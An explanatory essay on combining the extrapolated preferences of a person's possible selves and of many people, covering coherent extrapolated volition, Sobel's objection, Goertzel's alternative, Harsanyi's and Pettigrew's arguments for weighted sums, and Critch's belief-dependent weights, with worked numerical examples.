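# Combining the extrapolated preferences of many possible selves and many people: the weighted sum and its problems

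## Extrapolated preferences, and why one person can have several sets of them

Extrapolated preferences are the preferences a person would have if something about them changed, for instance if they knew more, had longer to think or had more self-control. Moral philosophers use the idea to say what is good for someone, because getting what one actually wants can turn out badly. Some writers on artificial intelligence have proposed that a very capable AI should work out what people would want with better information and longer reflection, and act on the result. They propose this because nobody can write down everything people value, and such an AI might cause a disaster by pursuing a faulty list of goals. The best-known such proposal is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky published in 2004.

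Extrapolating a person's preferences means working out what they would want after the stated changes, and this can have more than one result. Each result is a possible version of the person, and these versions can disagree about what to do, just as different people can. The simplest way to combine their preferences is to express each version's preferences as numbers, multiply them by a weight given to that version, and add the results.

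### Fred and the two boxes

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) gives the example of Fred, who faces two boxes, one containing a diamond and the other empty. Fred wants the diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Somebody who knows this and gives him box A does what he asked without helping him. Yudkowsky calls the request for box A Fred's decision, and uses "volition" for the sense in which Fred wants box B.

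Yudkowsky lists several ways to describe what goes wrong when Fred gets box A. Fred would have been happier with box B. He will predictably look back and wish he had chosen differently. He wanted "the box containing the diamond", and named box A only as a guess at which one that was. If he had known which box held the diamond, he would have chosen box B. These descriptions agree in Fred's case, but they can disagree in others. For example, a drug could leave Fred perfectly happy with an empty box that he would not have picked if he had been informed.

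People often extrapolate each other's preferences. In an example from an explanatory page on LessWrong, an online forum, a friend asks for orange juice from the refrigerator. There is none, but there is lemonade, so you bring that, guessing that your friend would ask for it if they could see the shelves. Extrapolation usually adds knowledge, as in this example, more time for arguments, and more self-knowledge and self-control. A man set on revenge might give it up after a long talk about what revenge does to civilizations over time. Someone who campaigns to outlaw green shoes, and sincerely believes the motive is kindness, might stop after seeing a printout of their own emotions that shows a good deal of bitterness towards people who wear green shoes.

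Yudkowsky calls the extrapolation procedure a "dynamic". It takes in knowledge about Fred, which for an advanced AI might include a complete readout of his brain, along with whatever else the AI knows, and outputs a statement of what Fred wants. Yudkowsky describes the step in between only as "something complicated". He also points out that using the label doesn't guarantee that a process finds what Fred wants, since it could be applied to one that imagines Fred replaced by a potted plant and reads meaning into the waving of the leaves.

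The 2004 essay defines humanity's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) as what people would wish if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and had grown up farther together, so far as those wishes converge. LessWrong's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, which lists Yudkowsky as an editor and was last updated in August 2023, restates this more plainly. The AI would do what people now alive would want if they knew everything the AI knew, could think as fast as the AI and consider all the arguments, knew themselves perfectly, and had better self-control, to the extent that most of them would then predictably want the same things. That last condition combines people's preferences by requiring agreement, so it is an alternative to the weighted sum.

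### Utility functions and gambles

To add up what several versions of Fred want, somebody first has to express their wants as numbers. The standard tool is a utility function, which assigns a number to every outcome. A gamble, in this vocabulary, is any list of possible outcomes with a probability attached to each, whether or not money or dice come into it. The expected utility of a gamble is what you get by multiplying each outcome's number by its probability and adding the products:

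$$EU = p_1u_1 + p_2u_2 + \dots + p_nu_n$$

A utility function describes a chooser correctly if, between any two gambles, the chooser prefers the one with the higher expected utility.

Suppose Fred's utility function gives 1 to the diamond, 0 to an empty box and 0.3 to a silver coin. The 0.3 means that Fred finds the coin for certain just as good as a 30% chance of the diamond and a 70% chance of nothing, because 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3. He would give up the coin for a 40% chance of the diamond, but not for a 20% chance. So the utilities measure how strong each of Fred's preferences is relative to his others, which a ranking of the three outcomes would leave out.

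Fred's numbers contain no other information. If we multiply them all by ten and add five, the diamond gets 15, the coin 8 and the empty box 5. The coin still equals the 30% gamble (0.3 × 15 + 0.7 × 5 = 8), and all his other choices stay the same. The zero point and unit of a utility function are arbitrary, like those of the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales. This doesn't matter when Fred is choosing for himself, but it becomes a serious problem when we want to add his numbers to someone else's.

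A person has a utility function only if their preferences are consistent. Someone who prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples does not have one, because the utility of apples would have to be both higher and lower than that of cherries.

In the two-box case, suppose Fred is 70% sure that the diamond is in box A. For him, box A has an expected utility of 0.7 and box B has 0.3, so he asks for box A. Once he learns that the diamond is in box B, box A is worth 0 and box B is worth 1. Learning this changes his probabilities but not his utility function, so every version of Fred who knows where the diamond is will choose box B. Extrapolation can produce rival versions of a person when it changes the utility function itself, but not when it only replaces false beliefs with true ones.

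### How the versions multiply

Yudkowsky's harder question for Fred is what the code of a safe and helpful AI should look like. Fred is a fictional hunter-gatherer whose people have never heard of artificial intelligence. To answer, he would need years of education rather than a single fact. He would also have to answer moral questions that he does not yet know how to ask, and he might have to become smarter. Yudkowsky accepts that this process could have more than one outcome. Freds in different "Everett branches", the parallel histories that one interpretation of quantum mechanics allows for, would probably write different AIs. Yet today's Fred already has some relevant wishes. He may not know what a paperclip or a solar system is, but he would not want anyone to build an AI that covered the solar system with paperclips.

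For describing such cases the essay offers three quantities, which Yudkowsky calls ad hoc and expects to replace: spread, muddle and distance.

Spread is the extent to which a person's extrapolation is unpredictable or has several probable results. Fred might predictably want a banana tomorrow, predictably not want one, or have a 30% chance of wanting one. That chance may come from quantum randomness, from facts that are settled but unknown, or from a calculation too large for anyone to carry out. Yudkowsky calls all three spread, but they differ in a way that will matter for the weights. If the 30% reflects a fact nobody has looked up, there is already a true answer about Fred and the AI is merely unsure of it, whereas if it reflects quantum randomness, there is no true answer in advance. Social interaction adds to the spread, because CEV extrapolates people as they would grow up together.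 Yudkowsky grants that such interaction is probably impossible to predict in practice, though he thinks it no harder to predict than a single mind.

A person's preferences are muddled when they contradict each other. Fred, for example, would not want a banana if he got one tomorrow, but if he did not get one he would complain indignantly that he had wanted it. No utility function fits muddled preferences, so the extrapolation has to repair the contradiction, and there may be several ways to do so. In the earlier circle of apples, bananas and cherries, reversing any one of the three preferences breaks the circle, but which fruit ends up ranked first depends on which preference is reversed. Each repair changes only one preference, so counting changes gives no reason to choose one repair over another.

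Distance measures how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the present person. At a short distance, Fred would readily agree once he heard it explained. At a medium distance, he would need extended education and argument before the wish became obvious in hindsight. At a long distance, he would find it blankly incomprehensible, which Yudkowsky distinguishes from finding it outrageous. Someone therefore has to decide where to stop extrapolating, though distance alone does not produce rival versions of Fred. Fred after a week's thought, Fred after ten years of study and Fred after a thousand years of growth may have three different opinions, and all of them are extrapolations of Fred. When people extrapolate each other, Yudkowsky would stop early, at the point where a friend would readily agree, because people do it badly and like to meddle in each other's lives "for their own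 good". He thinks that different precautions apply to an AI, so that stopping point does not carry over.

The order in which arguments and experiences arrive is another source of difference. The LessWrong page separates valid arguments from things that merely change minds, such as, in an extreme case, a pattern of rotating spirals that would in effect hack a human brain. It proposes to draw the line by conditions that people would themselves endorse. Even if only valid arguments get through, they have to come in some order, and somebody who first meets a powerful case for a life of religious devotion may judge a later case for a life of scientific curiosity by standards the first one has shaped. Order might stop mattering once a mind has considered all the arguments, as the restatement of CEV asks, but this is a conjecture about minds that nobody has been able to observe. It is less plausible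 for experiences than for arguments, since a person who has raised children or gone to war cannot then find out what life is like for someone who never did.

The result also depends on which traits the extrapolation improves. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred decides to murder Steve. He says that Steve hurts people and must be stopped, but an inspection of his mind shows that he simply hates Steve. Fred also believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill, and hopes one day to be free of it. Yudkowsky extrapolates that hope, finds that a less hateful Fred would be horrified by the plan, and concludes that Fred's volition does not include the murder. Most readers will agree. In *Coherent Aggregated Volition*, Ben Goertzel (2010), who researches artificial general intelligence, showed how much of that agreement comes from the example by retelling the story almost word for word with a marriage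 in place of the murder. Fred wants to marry Susie, believes that sex appeal is never a proper reason to marry, and hopes to outgrow lust. When the attraction is reduced, the extrapolated Fred is disgusted by the match. Although the procedure is the same, Goertzel expects that most people would be extremely wary of a machine that imposed its conclusions on them.

Yudkowsky proposes that the dynamic first work out which of his desires Fred wants included, and only then what the extrapolated Fred wants. This helps with the hatred, but it helps less if Fred wishes both to be gentler and to be fiercely loyal to his own people, and has never had to choose. Yudkowsky acknowledges in the 2004 essay that extrapolating a person's wish to be better can narrow the spread or widen it. It can narrow the spread because someone torn between Detroit and Salt Lake City might, if he were nicer, predictably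 move to Australia. It can widen the spread because uncertainty about what kind of person to become may carry over into hundreds or millions of other decisions.

### Sobel's objection: too many voices

Philosophers met the same difficulty in theories of what is good for a single person, before anyone applied extrapolation to AI. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, gives the example of a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible and the marriage would fail. Getting what she wants would not benefit her. Full-information theories, which Richard Brandt developed in 1979 and Peter Railton in 1986, therefore base a person's good on what she would want if she were fully informed. In the form most relevant here, a thing is good for a person if an ideal version of that person, with all the facts and no errors of reasoning,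 would advise the actual one to pursue it.

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argued that the approach is unworkable. Commentators call one of his objections "too many voices". An ideal version of a person still has a point of view, which changes with time and experience. The theory was supposed to provide one ideal adviser, but it produces many and doesn't specify what to do when their advice conflicts.

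The objection rests on Sobel's claim that some lives have to be lived to be judged properly. Reading about life as a monk, for example, will not tell you all you need to know about how good it would be for you. *Against utilitarianism*, a reconstruction of the argument by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, describes two models of how an adviser could come to know many lives in this way. On the serial model, the adviser lives one life after another and remembers them all. By the tenth life, memories of the other nine colour everything, so the adviser no longer learns what that life would be like for someone who had lived no other. On the amnesia model, the adviser forgets each life before starting the next and recovers all the memories at the end. The adviser can then judge each life from the inside without being influenced by the others. But the adviser judges from a different standpoint each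 time, so the judgements can conflict, and the self that finally remembers everything looks back from a standpoint that none of the earlier selves shared.

Gwern lists some replies. One is to weigh the conflicting judgements into a final one with an algorithm. This is roughly the weighted sum, but the algorithm is so far unspecified. Another is to deny that the judgements would conflict, by arguing that a fully informed person would agree with themselves at all times. That would make the sum unnecessary, but it is a substantial claim about psychology and needs more support than the definition of "fully informed" can give. A third is to give up judging whole lives.

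Gwern replies by rejecting a different premise, that the adviser must never err. An adviser that is allowed to make mistakes can work with incomplete information and occasionally contradict itself. Gwern also argues that demanding perfection would rule out any ethical system that addresses hard enough cases. Stephen Campbell's 2006 master's thesis, which Gwern summarises, similarly describes an adviser that compares lives in pairs, uses a point system to break ties and cycles, and aims for a ranking that is accurate without being perfectly precise.

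This is a reasonable attitude for someone building a machine, up to a point. Tolerance for error helps when there is a right answer that the adviser might miss. But if two fully informed Freds disagree because nothing about Fred settles the question, choosing between them is neither correct nor mistaken. One reader of Gwern's post drew the natural conclusion that when informed selves recommend different lives, those lives may be incomparable, and that a theory of the good can leave them unranked, just as a definition of baldness need not classify every head. An AI facing a decision still has to do something, even if it only leaves the choice to Fred.

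Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, comes close to saying that the choice between possible versions of a person should be left to the present person. He argues that you cannot forever try to approximate the self you would become in ideal conditions, and that you also have to create yourself, often here and now. If he is right, some of the choice is up to the present person, and a calculation over the versions could inform it but not replace it.

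### A weighted average, or no extrapolation at all

The form of the weighted-sum proposal discussed here comes from a short exchange of comments on LessWrong in the early 2010s, under a post introducing the methods AI researchers use to learn and represent preferences. The post's author was interested in methods that recover a utility function from inconsistent behaviour, since human choices are inconsistent. One commenter did not see the point, because they thought coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) meant simulating a smarter version of a person and asking it what its utility function was. Another replied that one might ask the smarter version, might infer its utility function from its behaviour, or might find that the whole idea was confused. The exchange then turned to whether there is only one way to make a smarter version of someone and, if there are many versions with different utility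 functions, whether the AI should take a weighted average of those functions.

In the reply, the writer assumed that there are many ways to extrapolate a person's preferences, since a single one would be "implausibly neat". He worried about how anyone could trust a system to pick the right version. He had not thought of combining all his possible extrapolated selves, along with everyone else's, into a "weighted vector sum", but found it better than any alternative he could think of. The word "vector" fits because one can write a utility function as a list of numbers, one for each outcome, and add two such lists entry by entry. His endorsement was weak, and nobody in the exchange said where the weights would come from. But the sum has the merit of treating the several versions of one person and the several billion people as a single problem with a single answer, and any defence of it has to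 address whether they really are one problem.

Goertzel had drawn the opposite lesson in March 2010. He wrote that if Fred has inconsistent sides, there may be many Freds he could evolve into, depending on what happens to him and on the sometimes chaotic workings of his own mind. One can define the extrapolated Fred as the average of them all, but different kinds of average can give different answers. It is also unclear whether present-day Fred would regard all, or any, of these people as himself.

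The choice of average can change which plan ranks higher. Suppose that two future Freds rate one plan at 0.2 and 0.8 on a common scale, and both rate a second plan at 0.45. The first plan has the higher ordinary average, 0.5 to 0.45. The harmonic average (the number of ratings divided by the sum of their reciprocals) gives more weight to low ratings, and by that measure the second plan is higher, 0.45 to 0.32. No further fact about Fred would determine which average is correct.

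Goertzel responded by dropping extrapolation. His alternative, Coherent Aggregated Volition, starts from the goals people have now. It treats goals and beliefs together, because what a goal means depends on what its owner believes, and Goertzel calls a set of goals and beliefs a "gobs". Using a measure of how far apart two such sets are, an optimisation program searches for a single set that scores well on four criteria: logical consistency, compactness, average similarity to the sets people actually hold, and support from the evidence for its beliefs. This method could still correct Fred's mistake about the diamond, since the evidence favours box B. It would also take in Fred's hatred of Steve, along with everything else. Goertzel accepts that his method would probably keep more of what is bad in humanity than CEV would, but he sees an advantage in leaving people to outgrow their faults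 for themselves.

He also had a technical reason. In experiments with PLN, a system for probabilistic reasoning, he had started with inconsistent sets of beliefs and repaired them one belief at a time. The result was sometimes very different from the original set, even when there was a consistent set close to it. He concedes that this is not quite the same as extrapolating a person, and the experiments dealt with beliefs rather than wishes. But they show in a working system, as the fruit example does on paper, that repairing contradictions step by step may not keep the result close to the starting point.

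Coherent Aggregated Volition drops extrapolation, and with it the many future Freds, but it still needs an average over the whole population. Goertzel lists the choices it leaves open, including the kind of average, the weights on the four criteria and the measure of evidence. He calls this openness a feature. The method gives a family of possible goal systems, and he expects people to argue over the settings. He strongly suspects that CEV would have just as many settings if someone specified it as precisely, so that whether Fred "really" wants to marry Susie could depend on the value of some weighting parameter. According to LessWrong's *Coherent Blended Volition*, Goertzel introduced that name in 2012 because readers had confused aggregation with averaging, and he began speaking of a "conceptual blend" of different people's values.

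Anyone who wants to combine the versions has to make three separate choices, of units, weights and a rule of combination. Extrapolation might yield two versions of the man torn between Detroit and Salt Lake City. One gives Detroit a utility of 1 and Salt Lake City 0, and the other gives Detroit 0 and Salt Lake City 1. When their utilities are added, the cities tie. Multiplying the second version's numbers by ten would not change any choice that version makes, but Salt Lake City would then have the higher total, so the sum means nothing until something fixes the units. Even with the units fixed, the two versions might not deserve equal weight, since one may be far more likely to come about, or much closer to the man as he is today. Adding is also only one possible rule. An AI that acted only on what both versions want would not intervene in the choice of city, while two versions free to bargain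 might agree on six months in each.

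## The weighted sum and the argument for it

Suppose an AI has to decide what happens to a large tract of land, and only one person's wishes count. The land can stay wilderness, become a city, or become a mixture of small towns and protected forest. Extrapolation yields two versions of the person. Version A rates the wilderness 1, the city 0 and the mixture 0.6. Version B rates the wilderness 0, the city 1 and the mixture 0.6. If we always list the outcomes in that order, each version's utility function becomes a vector of three numbers:

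$$u_A = (1,\ 0,\ 0.6) \qquad u_B = (0,\ 1,\ 0.6)$$

Writing a utility function this way loses no information if the list of outcomes is finite, because the expected utility of any gamble can be calculated from the entries. If each version has a weight of one half, the weighted sum is (0.5, 0.5, 0.6), so the AI chooses the mixture, which neither version ranks first.

Opposed preferences cancel in this sum, as they did for Detroit and Salt Lake City, so the wilderness and the city get equal scores. The sum keeps preferences that both versions share. For example, both prefer the mixture to a coin toss between wilderness and city, which is worth only 0.5 to each of them, and the mixture keeps its advantage of 0.1 in the sum. If both versions rated a toxic waste dump at −1, it would also get −1 in the sum.

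The mixture wins only if the weights are nearly equal. If A has weight p and B has weight 1 − p, the three totals are p, 1 − p and 0.6, so the mixture has the highest total only when p is between 0.4 and 0.6. Outside that range, the version with the larger weight gets its first choice.

### Many people, each with several versions

When more than one person counts, the sum has two levels:

$$U(x) = \sum_i a_i \sum_k p_{ik}\,u_{ik}(x)$$

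Here x is an outcome, i indexes the people, and k indexes the versions of person i. The number u_ik(x) is the utility that version k of person i gives to x. The weight p_ik is how much that version counts among person i's versions, and each person's p_ik add up to one. The weight a_i is how much person i counts among all the people. U(x) is the combined utility of x, and the AI takes the option with the highest expected U. This assumes that the utility functions already share a common scale.

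Suppose a second person has an interest in the land, and extrapolation gives only one version of them, with utilities of 0.2 for the wilderness, 1 for the city and 0.3 for the mixture. The inner sum for the first person still gives 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6. If the two people count equally, the combined utilities are 0.35, 0.75 and 0.45, and the AI builds the city.

Multiplying out the brackets gives a single sum in which each version has the weight a_i × p_ik, so the second level adds no new arithmetic, but it does stop people from gaining influence by having many versions. If all three versions counted equally, the first person would hold two thirds of the total weight only because their extrapolation was less settled. The formula doesn't require the p_ik to be probabilities, although the letter p suggests that they are.

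### Harsanyi's theorem

An AI could combine the numbers in other ways, for example by judging each option by the lowest rating any version gives it. The best-known argument for adding them comes from the economist John Harsanyi's *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). Harsanyi wrote about individuals in a society, but the mathematics applies equally to versions of a person.

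The theorem assumes that each version has consistent preferences over gambles, meaning that they satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. One of these axioms is independence. For example, a version that prefers the wilderness to the city must also prefer a 30% chance of the wilderness to a 30% chance of the city when the other 70% is the same in both gambles. Anyone who satisfies the axioms has a utility function of the kind described earlier. The combined ranking must satisfy the same axioms, and everyone must use the same probabilities. The theorem also requires Pareto indifference, which means that whenever every version is indifferent between two gambles, the combined ranking must rank them equally. If all these conditions hold, the combined utility function is a weighted sum of the individual ones plus a constant, as *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences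 Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) states.

The proof is short if we write gambles as vectors too, with the probability of each outcome as the entries. Moving from one gamble to another changes these probabilities by a vector d, whose entries add up to zero because each gamble's probabilities add up to one. For instance, moving from wilderness for certain to a coin toss between wilderness and city gives d = (−0.5, 0.5, 0). A version's gain in expected utility from a move is u·d, which we find by multiplying the matching entries of u and d and adding the products. In this example, the gain is −0.5 for A and 0.5 for B. When u·d is zero, the version is indifferent to the move and the two vectors are perpendicular. Any vector whose entries add up to zero describes some move between gambles, if we scale it down enough to keep every probability between zero and one.

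Now take the combined utility function U, and find the vector closest to it among all those of the form

$$w_1u_1 + w_2u_2 + \dots + w_nu_n + c\,(1, 1, \dots, 1)$$

We call the remainder r. Because we chose the closest vector, r is perpendicular to every u and to (1, 1, …, 1), just as the shortest line from a lamp to the floor meets the floor at a right angle. Since r is perpendicular to (1, 1, …, 1), its entries add up to zero, so it describes a move between two gambles. Since r is perpendicular to every u, every version is indifferent between those gambles. By Pareto indifference, the two gambles are also tied in the combined ranking, so U·r = 0. The rest of U is perpendicular to r, so U·r equals r·r, the sum of the squares of r's entries. That sum is zero only if every entry is zero, so there is no remainder, and U is a weighted sum of the u's plus a constant that affects no choice.

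Harsanyi's own proof contained a mistake, according to *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026), but later writers supplied various sound ones. The same paper points out that when individual preferences are diverse enough, every logically possible ranking is some weighted sum of them. The preferences in the land example are that diverse. Weighting A and B at −5 each and adding 6, for instance, produces a perverse ranking that gives the wilderness 1, the city 1 and the mixture 0. Pareto indifference alone therefore rules out little.

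The stronger Pareto condition rules out the perverse ranking. It requires the combined ranking to place one option above another whenever every version prefers it. Both versions prefer the mixture to the coin toss, but the perverse ranking puts the toss first. More generally, the condition excludes negative weights. If no version's utility function is a weighted sum of the others plus a constant, there is a move between gambles that raises A's expected utility by some amount and everyone else's by a tiny fraction of that. Every version prefers the move, so U must rise. As the others' gains shrink toward zero, the rise in U approaches A's weight times A's gain, so A's weight cannot be negative. A longer argument covers the remaining cases.

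### What the premises cost, and what they leave open

The sum follows from the premises, so a critic has to reject one of them. The premise most open to challenge is that the combined ranking satisfies the axioms. *Measure of Morality* (2025), for example, derives each individual's utility function from the axioms but assumes the social one when it states the theorem. Without this premise, options could be ranked by their lowest expected rating. The wilderness and the city would each score 0, because for each there is a version that rates it at 0, but a coin toss between them would score 0.5. The toss would then be better than either of its possible results, which the independence axiom forbids.

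Some people think a fair ranking should behave this way. In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond objected to Harsanyi that tossing a coin for a benefit two people want can be better than giving it to one of them outright, even though the weighted sum ranks the two options equally. The objection has force when two people are involved, because the one passed over can complain of never having had a chance. It is less clear that a possible self who will never exist can make the same complaint.

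The Pareto condition is easier to defend, and it need not hold exactly. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) lets the combined ranking depart slightly from what everyone prefers, and proves that small departures still give a rule close to a weighted sum. This is useful for an AI that can only estimate what the versions want. But the result assumes that the combined ranking maximises expected utility, so it does not address Diamond's doubts.

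The theorem shows that some weights exist but does not help us choose them. It does not imply that the weights are equal, and *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) explains that it could not do so unless the scales of the utility functions had independent meaning. If we multiply B's utilities by ten and divide B's weight by ten, U stays the same. The theorem also applies only to one fixed set of utility functions. If extrapolation produced a third version of the landowner, the theorem would allow new weights for A and B.

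Harsanyi had a separate argument for equal weights, which the forum post *Harsanyi's simple "proof" of utilitarianism* quotes. He argued that someone judging a situation impartially would imagine having an equal chance of being in any individual's place. The expected utility of that gamble is the average of everyone's utilities. The weights are therefore equal because Harsanyi assumed equal chances. Applying the argument to versions of one person would require a justification for giving each version an equal chance.

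### Pettigrew's case for averaging one person's selves

In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2018), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew defends weighted averages with an argument designed for a single person whose values change during their life. His example is Aneri, who must choose between training for the police and working as a conservation officer. She now values conformity slightly more than self-direction, and police work would frustrate her. But people tend to take on the values of their jobs, so if she joined the police she would come to value conformity more, and the work would then suit her very slightly better than conservation suits her now. Pettigrew treats her past, present and possible future selves as a group whose attitudes need combining. Letting her present self decide would ignore how well police work would suit the person she would become, and letting a future self decide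 would ignore what she cares about now.

He argues that the group should combine utilities rather than rankings. Suppose three selves rate option A at 10, 4 and 7 and option B at 1, 5 and 3. Three other selves rate A at 5, 1 and 6 and B at 4, 10 and 4. The rankings are the same in both groups, because only the second self in each prefers B. But A averages 7 and B averages 3 in the first group, while A averages 4 and B averages 6 in the second. A rule that uses only rankings has to give both groups the same answer.

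His reason for averaging in particular is the principle that the combined attitudes should be no further from the individual ones than necessary, which he calls minimal mutilation. He illustrates it with three friends. Omar assigns the cinema a utility of 3 and darts 6, Pepijn assigns them 8 and 9, and Quentin assigns them 6 and 3. If the proposed group utilities are 6 for the cinema and 1 for darts, raising darts to 4 brings them closer to all three friends' utilities, so the original proposal was further from everyone's than necessary.

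If we plot the three friends as points on a graph, the weighted averages of their utilities fill the triangle between them. Pettigrew uses a theorem from the statistician Bruno de Finetti. For any proposal outside the triangle, some other proposal is closer to every friend. For a proposal inside it or on its edge, every alternative is further from at least one friend. The theorem measures closeness by straight-line distance, which Pettigrew derives, up to rescaling, from five conditions. One is that adding a new item on which two people agree leaves the distance between them unchanged. Another brings in the squares in Pythagoras's theorem. If two people rank a pair of options the same way and one of them swaps their own ratings of the two options, the distance must grow, and it must grow by the same amount whenever the gaps between each person's two ratings are the same.

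In the land example, a combined rating of (0.5, 0.5, 0.9) is further from both A and B than (0.5, 0.5, 0.6) is, so Pettigrew's principle excludes the first rating. Unlike Harsanyi's theorem, this argument doesn't assume that the combined ranking obeys the axioms, so it may persuade people who reject that premise. But a critic can ask why staying close to the numbers matters, when the versions care about which outcome they get. The corners of the triangle also pass the test, so the argument permits giving one self all the weight unless we add a rule against it. And rescaling one person's utilities moves the triangle, so we need a common scale first here too.

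Pettigrew adds that the ordinary theory of choice under uncertainty already averages selves. For each way the world might be, you have a "know-it-all counterpart" who shares your values and knows that the world is that way. An option's expected utility is the average of the values these counterparts would give it, weighted by your probability that each is right about the world. This makes the weighted sum look familiar, but only one of these counterparts is right about the world, whereas there may be no fact that makes A or B the right version of the landowner.

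### When the versions disagree about facts

Both arguments become harder to apply if the versions have different beliefs as well as different values. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives* states Harsanyi's theorem on the assumption that everyone agrees on the probabilities, and notes that the theorem fails when people use their own.

In one of Pettigrew's examples, Maura and Noni are deciding whether to see a film called *Washington* or stay at home. Both rate staying at home at 0. The film is either a biography of the president or a political drama set in the city. Maura rates the biography at 3 and the drama at −5, and is 75% sure that it is the biography. Noni's ratings are the other way round, and she is 75% sure that it is the drama. Each therefore expects 0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 5 = 1 from going, so both want to go. But if we average their utilities for each possible film, we get −1 for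 the biography and −1 for the drama. Staying at home therefore has the higher average whichever film it is, even though both want to go.

This is a general problem. Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser proved in 1979 that, roughly, a rule that combines people's probabilities and utilities separately must sometimes override a unanimous preference, unless it lets one person dictate. Philippe Mongin proved a related theorem in 1995, which Pettigrew describes. It shows that, for many sets of individuals with differing beliefs, no ranking that respects all their unanimous preferences can come from maximising expected utility with a single set of probabilities and utilities.

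Pettigrew gives up some of the unanimous preferences. Maura and Noni agree on going out only because they disagree about both the film and what makes a film good, and he sees no reason to preserve such an agreement. He gives the example of two historians, Khalid and Lana, who work in separate archives. Each has found one of two documents that together would prove a controversial theory, and each thinks the other is unlikely to have found the second one. Both therefore think the theory improbable, and a rule that preserved their agreement would give it a low probability even though their combined evidence proves it.

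Pettigrew's own rule uses the person's present probabilities together with an average of the selves' utilities. A self has a complaint if the decision ignores what that self values, but not if it rests on the best available estimate of the truth, because truth is the shared goal of all beliefs. The rule's answer can depend on how finely one describes the possibilities, a problem Matthias Hild identified in 2001 for methods of this type. In the cinema example, describing the outcome as "seeing *Washington*" gives an average of 1, while distinguishing the two possible films gives −1. Pettigrew shows that this can also happen within a single life, with a prospective parent whose values shift as they learn what their adopted child is like. Adopting scores 2 against 1 for not adopting under a coarse description, but 0 against 1 under a finer one. He replies that we should describe the possibilities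 finely enough to include everything that any of the selves will ever care about.

An AI that extrapolates people has a more direct remedy, since it can give every version whatever it knows. If it knows what the film is, Maura and Noni's agreement disappears. If the film is the biography, Maura's 3 and Noni's −5 add up to −2, and the sum is now resolving a plain conflict of values. The restatement of CEV in which people know everything the AI knows would remove many disagreements by giving people the same knowledge.

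Some disagreements would remain, because two people can have the same evidence and still reach different probabilities if they began with different assumptions about what is likely. An AI will also be uncertain about a good deal, and one version of a person may have a religious outlook that affects how they interpret the same facts. The AI could restore the theorem's premise by imposing its own probabilities on everyone. The justification would be the same as for giving Fred box B, since his guess was only a means to getting the diamond. This is convincing for diamonds and films, but less so when a belief is part of what someone values, as a belief in God often is. Replacing such a belief could leave a utility function that no longer makes sense to its owner.

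Another approach lets the group keep a set of probability assignments instead of a single one. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) reports that Kurata and Nakamura weakened the Pareto condition in 2025 and characterised rules under which, for each combination of the individuals' probability assignments, the group's set has a member that respects it. The 2026 paper describes this result as corresponding to its own main theorem. Different assignments in an AI's set may favour different actions, and the AI then needs a further rule for choosing between them.

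### Weights that follow the better predictor

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, made the opposite choice from Pettigrew by keeping the unanimous preferences and giving up fixed weights. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017), he considers two parties who jointly build a machine to act for them and whose beliefs still differ after each learns what the other believes. He asks which policies are Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy would be better for one party without being worse for the other, where each party judges by their own beliefs.

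In his example, a robot divides a cake between Alice and Bob, who each value a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. Sharing equally gives each of them 20. If the robot instead gives the whole cake to Alice when it looks red and to Bob when it looks green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this policy, although neither cares about the colour of cakes. No fixed pair of weights produces this policy. If Alice's weight is above two thirds, she always gets the whole cake; if it is below one third, Bob always does; and in between, they share. At exactly one third or two thirds there are ties, and Critch and Russell (2017) check in *Servant of Many Masters* that no way of breaking them gives both parties 27.

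To see which weights do work, start before the machine has observed anything. A Pareto-optimal policy maximises a weighted sum of the two expected utilities, with each party's expectation calculated from that party's own beliefs. Each expectation is itself a sum over the things the machine might observe, and in that sum every possible observation counts in proportion to the probability the party gave it. Once the machine has made an observation, only the part of the sum belonging to that observation still depends on what it does. What remains to maximise is

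$$w_1P_1E_1 + w_2P_2E_2$$

where P₁ and P₂ are the probabilities that the parties gave in advance to what the machine has seen, and E₁ and E₂ are their expected utilities from here on. In effect, the machine multiplies each party's weight by the probability that party gave to what happened.

Suppose two parties start with equal weights, and an event occurs to which they gave probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. Multiplying each party's weight by its probability gives 0.4 and 0.1, which rescale to weights of 0.8 and 0.2. After a second event with the same probabilities, the weights would be about 0.94 and 0.06. If the parties had agreed on the probability of every event, the weights would never change, so Harsanyi's formula is a special case of Critch's.

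In the land example, shifting weights can change the decision even though nobody learns anything about the land. Suppose A is 80% sure that a certain shipwreck lies off the coast, B is 80% sure that it doesn't, and the AI will find out before it acts. With fixed equal weights, both versions get the mixture, worth 0.6 to each. With shifting weights, finding the wreck gives A a weight of 0.8, and the totals become 0.8 for the wilderness, 0.2 for the city and 0.6 for the mixture. The AI therefore keeps the wilderness if there is a wreck and, by the same reasoning, builds the city if there isn't. Before the search, each version expects 0.8 from shifting weights and 0.6 from fixed ones, so both prefer shifting weights, although one of them will end up with nothing because of a fact unrelated to the land.

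Critch interprets the result as the parties settling a bet. If they choose a policy that leaves out a bet they would both like to make, each gives up an expected gain. He notes that the algebra also looks like learning which utility function is correct, with each party's values and predictions treated as a single hypothesis. But he calls that reading "a bit unnatural", because predicting well isn't evidence that one's values are right.

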